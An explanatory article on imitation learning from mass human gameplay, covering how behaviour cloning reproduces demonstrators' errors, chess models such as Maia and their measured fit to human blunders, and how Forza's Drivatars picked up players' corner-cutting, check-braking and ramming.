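# What imitation learning from mass human gameplay reveals about inheriting human flaws

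## What is imitation learning from gameplay, and what do the recordings contain?

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a computer system to act as recorded people acted. Engineers have used it to fly drones and steer cars, but games are an unusually rich source of recordings because enormous numbers of people play them, and servers, replay files and video sites preserve their play. The people in the recordings are called demonstrators, whatever their skill. Only a few are masters, and the recordings include blunders, wasted time, tricks the designers never meant to allow and, occasionally, abuse of other players.

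Basic imitation learning has no mechanism for copying only the good play. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, worked with recordings from an Xbox game and expected a system trained on them to pick up everything, including the habits of novices and malicious players. They based this expectation on how the training works rather than on a measurement, and compared such a system to a language model that gives toxic answers before its developers have trained it not to.

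### Copying as prediction

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) describes it as ordinary supervised learning applied to control and traces it to a self-driving vehicle from 1989. A recording is a series of moments, each with a situation, such as a chess position or the last few seconds of video, and an action, such as a move or a set of pressed keys. A neural network takes the situation as input and gives every possible action a probability. This rule from situations to probabilities is called the policy. During training, the program compares the network's probabilities with what the person did and adjusts the network to give that action a slightly higher probability next time, whether or not the action was good.

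The measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss. For a single recorded decision it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the action the person took. A network that gave that action a probability of 0.9 pays about 0.1; at 0.5 it pays 0.7, and at 0.01 it pays 4.6. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, who trained a system on Minecraft videos, write the quantity to minimise over a recording as

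Σ_t −log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

where π is the policy, a_t is the action at time t and o_1 to o_t are the video frames up to that time. The policy gets no later frames, since a player has none either.

What does a network end up with if it fits such data perfectly? Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked this out for an idealised case. There are k demonstrators, and each recorded action comes from one of them, picked at random. Write f_i(y|x) for the probability that demonstrator i chooses action y in situation x. The recorded actions then follow the average

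f(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

The expected loss in a situation is the sum of two parts. The first is the randomness of the recorded actions, which training can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's action probabilities are from the recorded ones and is zero only when they are equal. So with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function, the best fit is the average of the demonstrators.

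If 40% of players in a chess position take a poisoned pawn and 60% leave it alone, the best-fitting network gives the capture a probability of 0.4. This is true whether the same 40% of players always take the pawn or every player takes it 40% of the time. If a network had somehow learned that the pawn is poisoned and gave the capture a probability of only 0.1, its average loss in this position would be 0.98, compared with 0.67 for the network that reproduces the mistake at its full rate. Training would then push the probability back towards 0.4. The averaging result also limits how well a policy can score. A policy that plays the exact average gets the average of the demonstrators' scores, which cannot be higher than the best demonstrator's.

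Real recordings differ from this picture. A demonstrator who plays ten games a day counts for ten times as much as one who plays one. Demonstrators also face different situations. Zhang and colleagues point out that after about move 15 almost every chess game is in a unique position, so the network has to fill in from similar ones. The average is best read as the training target.

### From probabilities to play, and how to measure it

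A policy only supplies probabilities, and something still has to choose. The usual way is to draw an action at random in proportion to them, after a correction by a setting called the sampling temperature, written τ. The correction raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as the network learned them. With the poisoned pawn, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the chance of the blunder from 40% to about 31%, and a temperature of 0.1 lowers it to under 2%. Near zero, the system always takes its most probable action. Above 1, play becomes more erratic. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1.5. (The formula in their proofs is slightly different and does not give back the learned probabilities at τ = 1, but it has the same limit near zero.)

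This helps only if the most probable action is good. If 60% of players had taken the pawn, a temperature of 0.1 would have raised the chance of that blunder from 60% to 98%.

Researchers use ratings to tell whether a system plays better or worse than its demonstrators. A rating estimates a player's strength from results against other rated players. In the Elo system, a player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points, and one rated 400 above should score about 91%. Glicko-2, a later system, also tracks how uncertain each rating is. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough range for chess of 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans, though the numbers vary between pools of players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020),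 which introduced the human-imitating chess model Maia, found the rating scale quite robust in practice for sorting chess players, although a single number cannot describe how someone plays.

### Where the recordings come from

An online game server has to process every move, so logging the moves takes little extra work. The largest public log comes from Lichess, a free chess server, which has released 7,949,495,674 rated games of standard chess played between January 2013 and June 2026. Each record contains the moves, both players' Glicko-2 ratings, the time limit and the result. Records of games since April 2017 also include the time left on the clock after each move. About 6% of the games include evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person, so the errors in those games are already identified.

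In the sample game record that Lichess publishes, White, rated 2100, has 14 seconds left and makes a move that turns a level position into one roughly three pawns worse. Black, rated 2000, soon makes a mistake that loses almost all of that advantage. White blunders again with two seconds left and loses on time. Both are strong club players, and a network trained on the file would be given all of these moves as examples to copy. Research in this area often defines a blunder as a move that lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

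Researchers rarely use the log unchanged. Most Lichess games come from players in the middle of the skill range, so Monroe and colleagues, who used fast "blitz" games from January 2023 to July 2025, resampled them so that all skill levels counted equally. They also discarded moves made after a player first dropped below 30 seconds, because play under time pressure is noisier. That rule would remove most of the problems in the sample game. Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games from 2023 and kept only those between players below a chosen rating. They gave their network the moves and the result but no ratings.

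Cheating is harder to filter out. Lichess tags accounts that declare themselves to be bots, but a person who secretly copied an engine's moves would look like any other player, so the engine's inhumanly good moves would count as human. The ratings also have small defects because some players managed to play rated games against themselves before March 2016 and again in June 2020.

Jelley and colleagues used recordings from a console game, *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four team game released for the Xbox in 2020. The recordings contain 71,940 runs, each following one player through one of 8,788 matches, and total 9,875 hours of play. The researchers describe the set as unfiltered. They sampled it ten times a second, which gives about 355 million decisions.

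Replay files are similar to server logs. A game such as *StarCraft II* saves each player's commands, and the software can rerun the match from them to recover what each player could see and how they responded. AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* system, began by imitating the play recorded in such files. Baker and colleagues name chess, Go and *StarCraft* as rare cases where large sets of recordings that included the players' actions already existed.

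For most games, recordings do not exist, and one way to get them is to pay people to play. Open-P2P, a dataset released by Yue and colleagues, holds more than 8,300 hours of play in about forty games, including *DOOM*, *Need for Speed*, *Fortnite* and a dozen small games on Roblox. A program captured the screen, keyboard and mouse 20 times a second, producing about 600 million pairs of image and action. The players were experienced and were told to record only active play, leaving out lobbies and waiting. *Pixels to Play*, an earlier paper from the same project (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025), mentions that the players were paid and played games chosen for them.

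Software then flagged a recording if one key was down for more than 60% of it, if more than six keys were down at once or if too little happened. It also flagged recordings to which a small, already trained policy assigned a low probability, and people reviewed everything the software had flagged. Because the policy was trained on typical play, its check flags unusual play but misses mistakes that everyone makes.

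Under 1% of Open-P2P comes instead from sessions in which a trained model played while a person watched. When the model got stuck, the person took over and steered it back to a sensible state. Only the person's actions went into training.

Web video is far more plentiful than any of this, but it doesn't record which buttons the player pressed. The 2022 Minecraft project used a second network to infer them. Baker and colleagues first recorded 1,962 hours of play by hired contractors, including key presses and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. Inferring an action from its result is much easier than predicting what a person will do next. For example, if the next frames show the player in mid-air, the player pressed "jump". The network got 90.6% of key presses right on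 held-out contractor play. The team then ran it over the web videos and trained the policy by behaviour cloning, treating the inferred actions as if they had been recorded.

The contractors earned $20 an hour, and the advertisement said they needed no experience of Minecraft. Their skill matters little here because their play trained the network that fills in the labels. The demonstrators are the people in the videos, and the search terms influenced who they were. The appendices to *Video PreTraining (VPT)* list the queries, which include "minecraft survival for beginners", "minecraft survival for noobs" and "how to play minecraft". Such searches find tutorials by competent players as well as first attempts by poor ones, but they favour the opening stages of the game. The team rejected videos whose titles or descriptions contained words such as "multiplayer", "timelapse" or the name of a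 console, which left about 270,000 hours. A classifier trained on 8,800 hand-labelled frames then cut these to about 70,000 hours of "clean" footage, which meant footage in the right game mode with no logos, adverts or webcam picture over the game, regardless of how well the person played or behaved.

NitroGen, a system from the chip maker NVIDIA, recovered the missing actions from the video. Some players broadcast with an input overlay, a small drawing of a gamepad in the corner of the screen on which the pressed buttons light up. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) collected 71,000 hours of such footage from 38,739 videos by 818 people. Its software finds the gamepad by matching it against about 300 templates, and a network then reads the buttons, with 96% accuracy, and the tilt of the sticks. The overlay was then masked so that the policy could not read the actions from it.

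They also removed idle play because the model, when trained on all 71,000 hours, pressed nothing far too often, a problem the Minecraft team had encountered earlier. So they kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, which left 40,000 hours. This rule also removes patient play, such as standing still to study a boss's attack pattern.

The 818 broadcasters are not a representative sample of players. They contributed an average of 87 hours of raw video each. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the hours and platform games another 18%, while strategy games, which people mostly play with a keyboard, account for very little. Input overlays come from speedrunning, the hobby of finishing a game as fast as possible, often with the help of glitches. Magne and colleagues note that casual players now use overlays too, and that they searched for a range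 of skill levels, but they don't report how much speedrunning remains in the data.

NitroGen uses flow matching instead of the cross-entropy training described above. The program adds random noise to a recorded sequence of 16 actions, and the network learns the direction that leads back to the original sequence. In the ideal case, this also reproduces the spread of actions in the data, so the lesson of the averaging result should still apply, although the proof by Zhang and colleagues does not cover flow matching.

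Inferring actions introduces errors that no player made. For example, the labelling network may miss a key press, and the policy then learns from the incorrect label. The accuracy figures come from recordings made for testing, and the network may well be less accurate on ordinary web video.

### Four kinds of flaw

The term "human flaws" is too imprecise for what these recordings contain, because a method that removes one flaw can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

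An idiosyncratic error is a mistake that differs from player to player, so it is a minority choice in any one situation. Zhang and colleagues describe the purest case, a player who knows the best move but sometimes picks a move at random. If this happens 30% of the time and there are 30 legal moves, the player goes wrong in 29% of positions, but each wrong move has a probability of only 1%, against 71% for the right one. A clone of this player makes mistakes just as often when it samples at temperature 1, but near temperature zero it plays perfectly because it picks the most probable move.

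Shared errors are mistakes that most players make in the same situation, such as grabbing the pawn that 60% of players took. A low temperature makes the model repeat these errors even more often than players do. Which errors count as shared depends on whose games are in the data. For example, suppose a trap catches 70% of weak players and 10% of strong ones. In a corpus with equal numbers of both, it catches only 40% of players, so a low temperature removes the error. In a corpus of weak players alone, the same temperature makes the error nearly certain. This is one reason some researchers use skill conditioning, which gives the model a player's rating as an input so that it predicts play at that level.

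Exploits are moves that the game permits but its designers did not intend, such as cutting a corner to gain time in a race. They help players win races and raise their ratings, so keeping only the best players' recordings could easily increase the share of exploits in the data. Whether an exploit is a flaw depends on what the person training the system wanted.

The last kind of flaw is a breach of manners or rules, such as insulting an opponent, sabotaging one's own team, abandoning a match, or secretly using an engine. Some of these lose games and some win them, but the score doesn't measure what is wrong with them. The datasets differ in how much of this behaviour they could contain. A Lichess game file has moves and clock times but no chat. The Minecraft team tried to exclude multiplayer videos, so the recordings should show few other players to mistreat. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* considers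 that someone might spell out an offensive message in blocks and that the model could learn to do the same, but dismisses this as too rare to matter much. The *Bleeding Edge* matches are unfiltered and have eight people each, so they could contain more bad behaviour.

Games suit the study of inherited flaws in ways that few other human activities do. Even at 40 moves a game, counting both sides, the Lichess files hold over 300 billion decisions, enough to estimate how often players of a given strength go wrong in a given kind of position. Ratings measure the skill of both people and the systems that copy them. Chess also has an agreed goal and an engine that can evaluate every move against it, so a researcher can identify an error without relying on anyone's opinion.

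These advantages are smaller outside chess. Minecraft has no fixed goal, and the people recorded for Open-P2P in *Goat Simulator* were presumably not trying to win anything. No game has an engine that scores manners, so someone has to define a breach of manners before anyone can count breaches.

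## How closely do trained models reproduce human mistakes?

Chess sites offered artificially weak opponents long before anyone trained a network on human games, usually by limiting how far ahead a strong engine could look. Many players felt that these weakened engines were easier to beat but no more human. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* tested that impression in 2020 and offered Maia as an alternative.

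The study measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from recorded games in which the program's top choice is the move the person played. This has since become the standard measure. The test positions came from Lichess and were divided into nine sets of roughly 500,000, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. The sets excluded the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left.

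Fifteen versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth, matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest versions were the best predictors of players at almost every level. Reducing Stockfish's search depth makes it lose more games, but it does not make it reproduce the mistakes of weaker players.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself, did somewhat better. The best of eight versions saved at different stages of its training matched 46% of human moves. Again, none fitted a particular skill level. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

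Maia uses the same kind of network as Leela but learns from human games. Its developers trained nine networks, one per rating band, on 12 million games each. Leela needs no more games than that to go from random moves to superhuman play, so the difference comes from what the network learns to predict, not the amount of data. At their best, the networks for 1100-rated and 1900-rated players predicted 50.8% and 52.9% of human moves, respectively. Even the worst pairing, the 1900 network predicting 1100-rated players, scored 46%, the same as Leela's best. Each network did best near its own band, usually one band above it, perhaps because stronger players are more predictable.

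The networks for players rated 1100 and 1900 still chose the same move in 65% of positions, so much of what the nine networks learned applies to players across the whole range.

The developers also sorted the test moves by quality. Every system matched good moves more often than bad ones, and every Maia network matched more moves than every Leela version at almost every level of quality, including blunders. This is good evidence that Maia copies some human mistakes, mostly ones that many players share. A network matches a blunder only when it gives that blunder the highest probability of any move, which normally means the error is common. Even a perfect model would almost never match an error that few players make.

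### Predicting that a blunder is coming

The 2020 paper also describes a network trained to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, but not which move it would be. It learned from 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves in Lichess games that came with Stockfish evaluations. The test set held 9 million of each, so guessing would score 50%. Given only the board, the network was right 67.7% of the time. Adding the players' ratings, their remaining time and the engine's evaluation raised this to 71.7%. A random forest, a simpler statistical method, scored 56.4% and 63.0% with the same two sets of inputs.

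People's blunders are therefore partly predictable from the position. However, testing on equal numbers of blunders and other moves makes the network's warnings look more reliable than they would be in ordinary play, where blunders are rarer. If one move in twenty were a blunder and the network were equally accurate on blunders and other moves, only about 12% of its blunder predictions would be correct.

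In a second version, the networks were given positions that more than ten players had faced and predicted whether over 10% of those players had blundered. The best network was right 76.9% of the time. The developers suggest that grouping the decisions reduces noise, which makes sense because one player's lapse of attention has little effect on a group's blunder rate, while the difficulty of the position still does. Exact positions recur mainly in openings and endgames, though, so this result provides almost no evidence about the middlegame.

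The developers tried using Maia itself to flag blunders, and the specialised networks did far better. Maia's probabilities may misstate how likely a blunder is, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the specialised networks had learned from labelled blunders, and the best of them also had the clock and the engine's evaluation as inputs.

### Why search made the predictions worse

Strong engines search before choosing a move, rather than simply playing the one their network prefers. In each trial, they try a move, follow it with likely replies and evaluate the resulting positions. Maia's developers expected search to matter and tested a version that ran ten trials before each move. Its rate of matching human moves was 5 to 10 percentage points lower than Maia's without search, and running more trials per move made no difference.

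Search can make a program play better but predict human moves less accurately. If most players at some level take a poisoned pawn because they overlook the refutation, a network trained on their games will rate the capture as the most likely move. The network has only learned which moves people choose, so it reproduces the oversight without calculating anything. When search is added, a few trials reveal that the capture loses, and the program leaves the pawn alone, so it no longer predicts the move most of those players make.

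### Better predictors since 2020

Because the original Maia uses a separate network for each of nine rating levels, it may predict that players at one level find the right move in a position, players one level up blunder, and players above them find it again. Real players improve more steadily. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine networks with one, *Maia-2*, which takes both players' ratings as input. The predicted probability of the correct move rose at every step up in rating in 1% of positions with the original Maia and 27% with Maia-2.

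On the original Maia test games, Maia-2 predicted human moves with an average accuracy of 53.3% across three skill groups, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. Using the best Maia network for each group would narrow the gap from 1.9 points to about 0.8, so some of it comes from making one Maia network cover every skill level.

The improvement is clearer in the probabilities. Maia-2 lowered perplexity from 4.67 to 4.07. Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss, and a perplexity of 4 is equivalent to spreading probability evenly over four moves. Tang and colleagues also found that Maia-2 usually gave a higher probability than the other system to the moves people had played. Its lead was larger for blunders and smaller errors than for the best moves, so skill conditioning seems to have helped most with predicting mistakes.

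Two later systems raised accuracy further. Allie treats a game as a text made of moves and predicts the next move as a language model predicts the next word. Maia-3, the human-imitating model that Monroe and colleagues built on their Chessformer design, takes in the 64 squares of the board, the seven previous positions and both ratings. They compared the systems on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games that Allie's developers had put together, so these figures share a test set:

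| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million in all | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, full version | 79 million | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model not built to imitate chess players, beat both early Maias, presumably because its training text included many game records.

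Small differences between papers' results mean little, even on the same test set. Siu and Istead (2026) reran the older systems on the Allie games for their paper on *UniMaia*, a chess model that users steer with written instructions. They got 50.4% for Maia, 52.3% for Maia-2, 55.0% for GPT-3.5 and 56.4% for Allie without search. The order is the same as in the table, but individual figures differ by up to 1.3 points.

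Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports 55.2% accuracy for Otter, a small model that takes the last 20 moves and the clock into account. The paper compares this with 53.3% for Maia-2, but that figure comes from the Maia-2 paper, which used other games, so the two-point lead may not be real. Comparisons between versions of Otter are more informative because they use the same 1.1 million positions. With only the board and the ratings, the model matched 47.6% of moves. Adding the move history raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2%.

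Otter's five-point gain from history is surprisingly large, given that Maia's developers found a gain of about three points and Monroe and colleagues found 1.4 for a small Maia-3. Some of the gain may come from a poor starting point, because Otter without history is much weaker than Maia-2, which has no history either. The gain is also almost equal at all ratings in Otter, whereas in Maia-3 it is concentrated among weak players. The result for the clock is harder to dismiss, and it held in all eleven rating bands.

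Maia4All imitates particular people rather than players of a given strength. Earlier attempts to fit Maia to one person needed about 5,000 of that person's games, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced this to about 20 games. They first trained Maia-2 further on players with long records, giving each player a short list of numbers that represents their habits. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar of these players and blends their numbers into a starting point. The program then adjusts only these blended numbers to fit the new player's moves. With 20 games per player, accuracy at predicting moves rose from 51.5% for plain Maia-2 to 53.2%.

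That gain affects which errors count as idiosyncratic. Some choices that look random across a population are one person's habits, and a model can predict them from that person's earlier games.

### Search, elite players and the game of Go

As the table shows, Allie's search raised prediction accuracy by 0.2 points, whereas Maia's search had lowered it. Allie's search runs more trials where the model predicts a person would think longer, and it uses a network trained on human games to estimate who will win.

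In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) found a larger benefit, but only for some players. His system keeps Maia-3 unchanged, takes its 16 most likely moves and has Stockfish evaluate each one. A small network then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities, and it can learn to disregard the evaluations where people would not have found the engine's moves. To isolate the effect of search, he trained two versions on identical data, one with the evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced the loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. They helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw and the player had avoided it.

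Human data are scarce above a rating of 3000. Before filtering, between 76% and 98% of the moves in Carlson's samples from that band came from declared bots or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its terms. After he removed these accounts, 105 people remained in the test for that band. Without this filtering, a model trained on a server's highest-rated players may learn to imitate engines instead of people.

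Carlson ran the test in Go as well as chess, with KataGo's human-imitation network in place of Maia-3 and KataGo's search in place of Stockfish. KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go at a superhuman level. The imitation network, which is separate and was added in 2024, predicts the moves of players of a given rank, or of professionals in a given period. KataGo can blend these predictions into its search to play in a human style.

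Search evidence made practically no difference for amateurs. It increased the loss by 0.12% for players of 5 to 6 dan, who are already strong amateurs, and reduced it by 0.04% for those of 7 dan and above. For professionals, it reduced the loss by 1.8% in games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% in games from 2025. Go players began to study with superhuman programs between those periods, so the similar gains suggest that the professionals were calculating, not just repeating moves they had learned from engines. The Go samples were small, with about 40,000 professional decisions for training, and the experiment measures what search adds, not how often KataGo's human network repeats human errors. Still, the result fits the account of Maia's failure with search. Calculation helps to predict people who calculate well, but for everyone else it tends to remove the mistakes the model should predict.

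### What matching moves leaves out

An accuracy of 57% has to be judged against a maximum below 100%, because players in the same position choose different moves, and one player may choose differently on another day. Monroe and colleagues separate the uncertainty that a better model could remove from the uncertainty that remains because players' choices vary. Weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, and accuracy for players of low and middling strength seems to level off at around 50%. Larger models improve predictions several times more for strong players, whose moves are consistent but harder to understand.

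It is uncertain how much of human error is pure chance. Some choices that seemed random became predictable when models were given the time on the clock, the move history or the player's identity. The highest accuracy a model can reach therefore depends on its input, and no recording includes everything that affected the player.

A more serious limitation is that move-matching accuracy cannot tell a faithful copy from an overcautious one. In the earlier example, 40% of players took the poisoned pawn, and one network gave the capture a probability of 40% and another only 10%. Both prefer to leave the pawn alone, so both match 60% of players. Siu and Istead also report expected accuracy, the average probability that a model gives to the move the person played, and in this example that measure favours the wrong model:

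| Measure | Model that gives the capture 40% | Model that gives the capture 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Move-matching accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Expected accuracy | 52% | 58% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 1.96 | 2.68 |
| Blunders when sampling at temperature 1 | 40% | 10% |

Perplexity is the only measure on which the faithful copy scores better. The choice of measure can also change the ranking of real systems. On a set of rapid games, Siu and Istead found that Allie matched 56.0% of human moves, compared with 54.9% for a version of UniMaia with extra training on timing. But Allie gave the moves people played a slightly lower average probability, 43.5% compared with UniMaia's 44.3%.

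Perplexity averages over all moves, most of which are sound, so a model could improve its score by predicting good moves better while still getting the number or severity of bad moves wrong.

Tarun Kumar S says that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders and expects all such models to do so, because blunders are rare and carry little weight in training. This is true of the model's preferred move, since a blunder is seldom the most common choice. The claim is less convincing for the model's probabilities, because the best-fitting network would reproduce even rare mistakes at their true rate. Otter might therefore blunder about as often as the players it learned from if it sampled its moves at temperature 1. The paper doesn't report a measured blunder rate that could settle this.

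Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, found that adding search to a chess model made it match players' individual moves less often but resemble their overall play more closely. They fitted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the past, including Capablanca and Kasparov. Adding search lowered the model's accuracy in predicting their moves from 45.5% to 26.3%. To compare overall play, they placed every move by the player and the model on a two-dimensional map, based on the board before and after the move, and counted the moves in each area. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), search reduced the difference between player and model from 0.141 to 0.101. Two samples of one player's own games differed by 0.046 on average.

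By that measure, the version that matched far fewer moves resembled human play more closely. Sogliuzzo and colleagues caution that search and the mapping may have smoothed out differences, and they list blunder rates among the things to check next. Such a map can also place a winning move close to a losing one.

A direct test would be to sample a move from the model at temperature 1 in each test position and use Stockfish to evaluate both that move and the human one. The comparison, made separately for each rating band, would cover how often the model's and the humans' moves are blunders and how much they worsen the position. The result would still depend on which human moves are included. Maia, Maia4All and Maia-3 all leave out moves made in the last seconds on the clock, when players blunder more, so a model could match the blunder rate in its training data and still blunder less often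 than the same people do over whole games.

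## Do models copy exploits and bad manners from players?

Racing games have no equivalent of a chess engine to determine whether a driver took an unfair shortcut or rammed a rival on purpose, but Microsoft's *Forza* series has copied its players for longer than almost any other commercial game. Since 2005, it has included computer opponents called Drivatars, a blend of "driver" and "avatar". For most of that time, the developers advertised them as copies of real people. Turn 10 makes *Forza Motorsport*, a circuit racing game, and Playground Games makes *Forza Horizon*, set in open countryside.

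### What a Drivatar learned

The idea of copying players' flaws goes back to a patent filed for Microsoft in 2003, *Personalized behavior of computer controlled avatars in a virtual reality environment* (Herbrich, Tipping and Hatton, 2006). Its inventors objected that computer drivers were too perfect because they followed an ideal path and corrected their course 50 or 60 times a second, while people brake too late or turn too sharply. The inventors wanted to copy a player's whole style, including the shortcomings. One of their drawings shows a practice lap in which the driver hits the wall, and they treat such mistakes as part of the appeal of racing against a person.

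The system they describe divides a track into short segments, such as a single sharp bend. While the player drives practice laps, the system records the path through each segment as a series of steering angles at fixed points. It can also record speed and braking. Several laps give several recorded paths, or racing lines, for each segment. To drive a new track, the system finds recorded segments that resemble the one ahead, then picks one of their lines at random or blends several, giving more weight to the closer matches. A separate control program steers the car towards the resulting line.

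Picking a line at random is like sampling at temperature 1. If the player hit the wall in one lap out of four, the copy would follow that lap's line about a quarter of the time. AI and Games' *How Forza's Drivatar Actually Works* (2021) describes a different rule for the early games. A small neural network proposed several actions with a confidence for each, and the car took the highest-rated one. This is closer to sampling at temperature 0, so the car would not repeat a one-off crash but would still brake late if the player usually did.

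Both rules concern the path around the track, not the treatment of other cars. Slides by Microsoft (2011) list the racing-line model as learned and "vehicle interaction and racing strategy" as built in. If the games followed that design, an early Drivatar could inherit its owner's habit of running wide but not of ramming other cars.

In 2013, *Forza Motorsport 5* moved Drivatars from their owners' consoles to Microsoft's servers. According to Xbox Wire's *Forza Horizon 2*, a 2014 article on Microsoft's news site, each Drivatar learned from its owner, and the system also studied the whole population of players. In a 2013 interview excerpted by Operation Sports, the game's director, Dan Greenawalt, said the system also logged how players set up a pass and where the other cars were, so the recordings now included how players behaved around other cars as well as how they drove.

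### Corner-cutting, check-braking and ramming

Greenawalt's example of what the system could pick up was check-braking, in which a driver suddenly brakes with a rival close behind. The system could learn this without a concept of check-braking, just by finding that many players braked in this situation, and on which tracks and in which cars they did it. His figure of 300,000 players in a million was an illustration, not a measurement.

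Greenawalt also told the magazine OXM that Drivatars had learned from players where and how to cut corners, according to ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5's Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI*. He said fast drivers were cleaner than slow ones but cut corners more. The game set its difficulty by choosing among players. Greenawalt explained in an earlier presentation, also covered by OXM, that the easy setting took Drivatars from the slow end of the population. If he was right about fast drivers, selecting for skill to raise the difficulty would have brought in opponents who hit other cars less but cut corners more.

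In racing, "cutting a corner" can mean leaving the track to save time, which is an exploit, or driving close to the inside of a bend, which is good technique. Greenawalt didn't specify which he meant. Xbox Wire reported that Drivatars in *Forza Horizon 2* unexpectedly began to find their own routes across country, but this is even weaker evidence of copied exploits because the game is designed for driving off the road.

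Accounts of ramming are more consistent. In 2013 Greenawalt denied that his team had trained Drivatars to hit people and blamed players who cut in front of the Drivatars and then slammed on the brakes. A year later, though, Xbox Wire presented some Drivatars' tendency to bounce off the player's car in tight turns as a sign of human character. Before *Forza Motorsport 6* came out in 2015, Turn 10's Bill Giese offered an explanation in GamesRadar's *The AI drivers in Forza 6 think rain is weird*. He said that people playing the career mode wanted to win and would hit anyone in the way, while people who mostly raced online were more polite and had "cleaner" Drivatars.

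In career mode the rivals are computer-controlled cars, so ramming them spoils nobody's race. A Drivatar trained on those races treats human opponents the way its owner treated those cars. Even if it copies its owner accurately, the same behaviour can be bad manners when the opponent is a person.

### One player or a whole population

Whether a model picks up a bad habit depends partly on whose play it copies. Suppose 30% of players always brake-check when a rival follows closely and the other 70% never do. A single network that cannot tell these players apart makes every car brake-check in 30% of these situations when sampled at temperature 1, and in none near temperature zero.

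If a separate model is trained on each player, about three in ten cars brake-check every time, at any sampling temperature, because that is those drivers' usual choice. Modeling players individually can therefore fully preserve a minority's bad habit that a single model of the whole population might lose.

Greenawalt said the Drivatar system learned from the player population that check-braking existed and where people used it, but players had to train their own Drivatars to do it. Maia4All similarly combines learning from the population with learning from individual players in chess.

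Fighting games offer clearer examples of each approach. *Tekken 8* (2024) builds a "ghost" from one player's fights. The ghost reproduces that player's taunts and dropped combos, which are attack sequences cut short by a mistimed button press. *Street Fighter 6* builds its V-Rival opponents from the ranked matches of many players. If only a few of those players taunt, a V-Rival that favours common actions will rarely taunt. *Tekken* players are well placed to recognise their habits because they can fight their own ghosts, but they may not know how often each habit occurs.

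Players usually raced against other people's Drivatars without knowing how those people drove. Most complaints about ramming therefore don't compare a Drivatar with its owner, but one player did so in *Drivatar tech and behavior*, a thread on the official *Forza* forum. He knew that his nephew would ram him at the first opportunity, but found that the nephew's Drivatar had none of this aggression and was not much like him. This is a single anecdote, and by then Turn 10 had added rules that could have made the Drivatar less aggressive.

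Turn 10 could have made the same comparison for thousands of players by checking whether owners who often hit other cars had Drivatars that did too, but its developers gave no such figures in their public explanations. The evidence that models inherit exploits or griefing (deliberately spoiling other people's play) is therefore testimony, without measurements like those from chess. Jelley and colleagues also did not measure the malicious play that they expected a clone to copy. The needless clicks that AlphaStar seems to have learned from *StarCraft II* players are better known, but they are wasteful rather than rude.

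### Rules on top of the learning

Turn 10 never relied only on copying players. Greenawalt said in 2013 that the system did not record certain behaviour, such as driving backwards or spinning the car in circles, because some players would be sure to try it. *AI and Games how Drivatars work*, forum user cormack12's summary of the AI and Games video, says that using other cars as a barrier to slow down in corners was also banned.

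*Forza* lets players rewind the last few seconds and try again. According to the same summary, the system ignored rewinds so that a player who redid every corner until it was perfect wouldn't produce a flawless Drivatar. The developers therefore filtered out misconduct but deliberately kept ordinary mistakes, which made the opponents seem human.

Other rules limited what a Drivatar could do after it had learned. *Forza Motorsport 6* added a switch to reduce aggression. In Gamereactor's *Your Forza 5 and Horizon 2 Drivatars are already racing*, Greenawalt promised that Drivatars would keep their humanity with the switch on but "won't drive like jerks". In a 2020 interview for Ars Technica's "War Stories" series, he described a system that combined neural networks with hand-written rules. Dexerto, reporting on that interview, wrote that the Drivatars of people who weren't the player's friends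 could not deliberately hit the player's car, however roughly their owners drove. The move to servers had also produced "weird inaccuracies", and the developers had to sort and refine the data to remove them.

Even a Drivatar's speed was partly artificial. When the computer cars got too far ahead, the game made them heavier or less powerful so the player could catch up. Losing to a friend's Drivatar, or beating it easily, therefore revealed little about how well it copied the friend.

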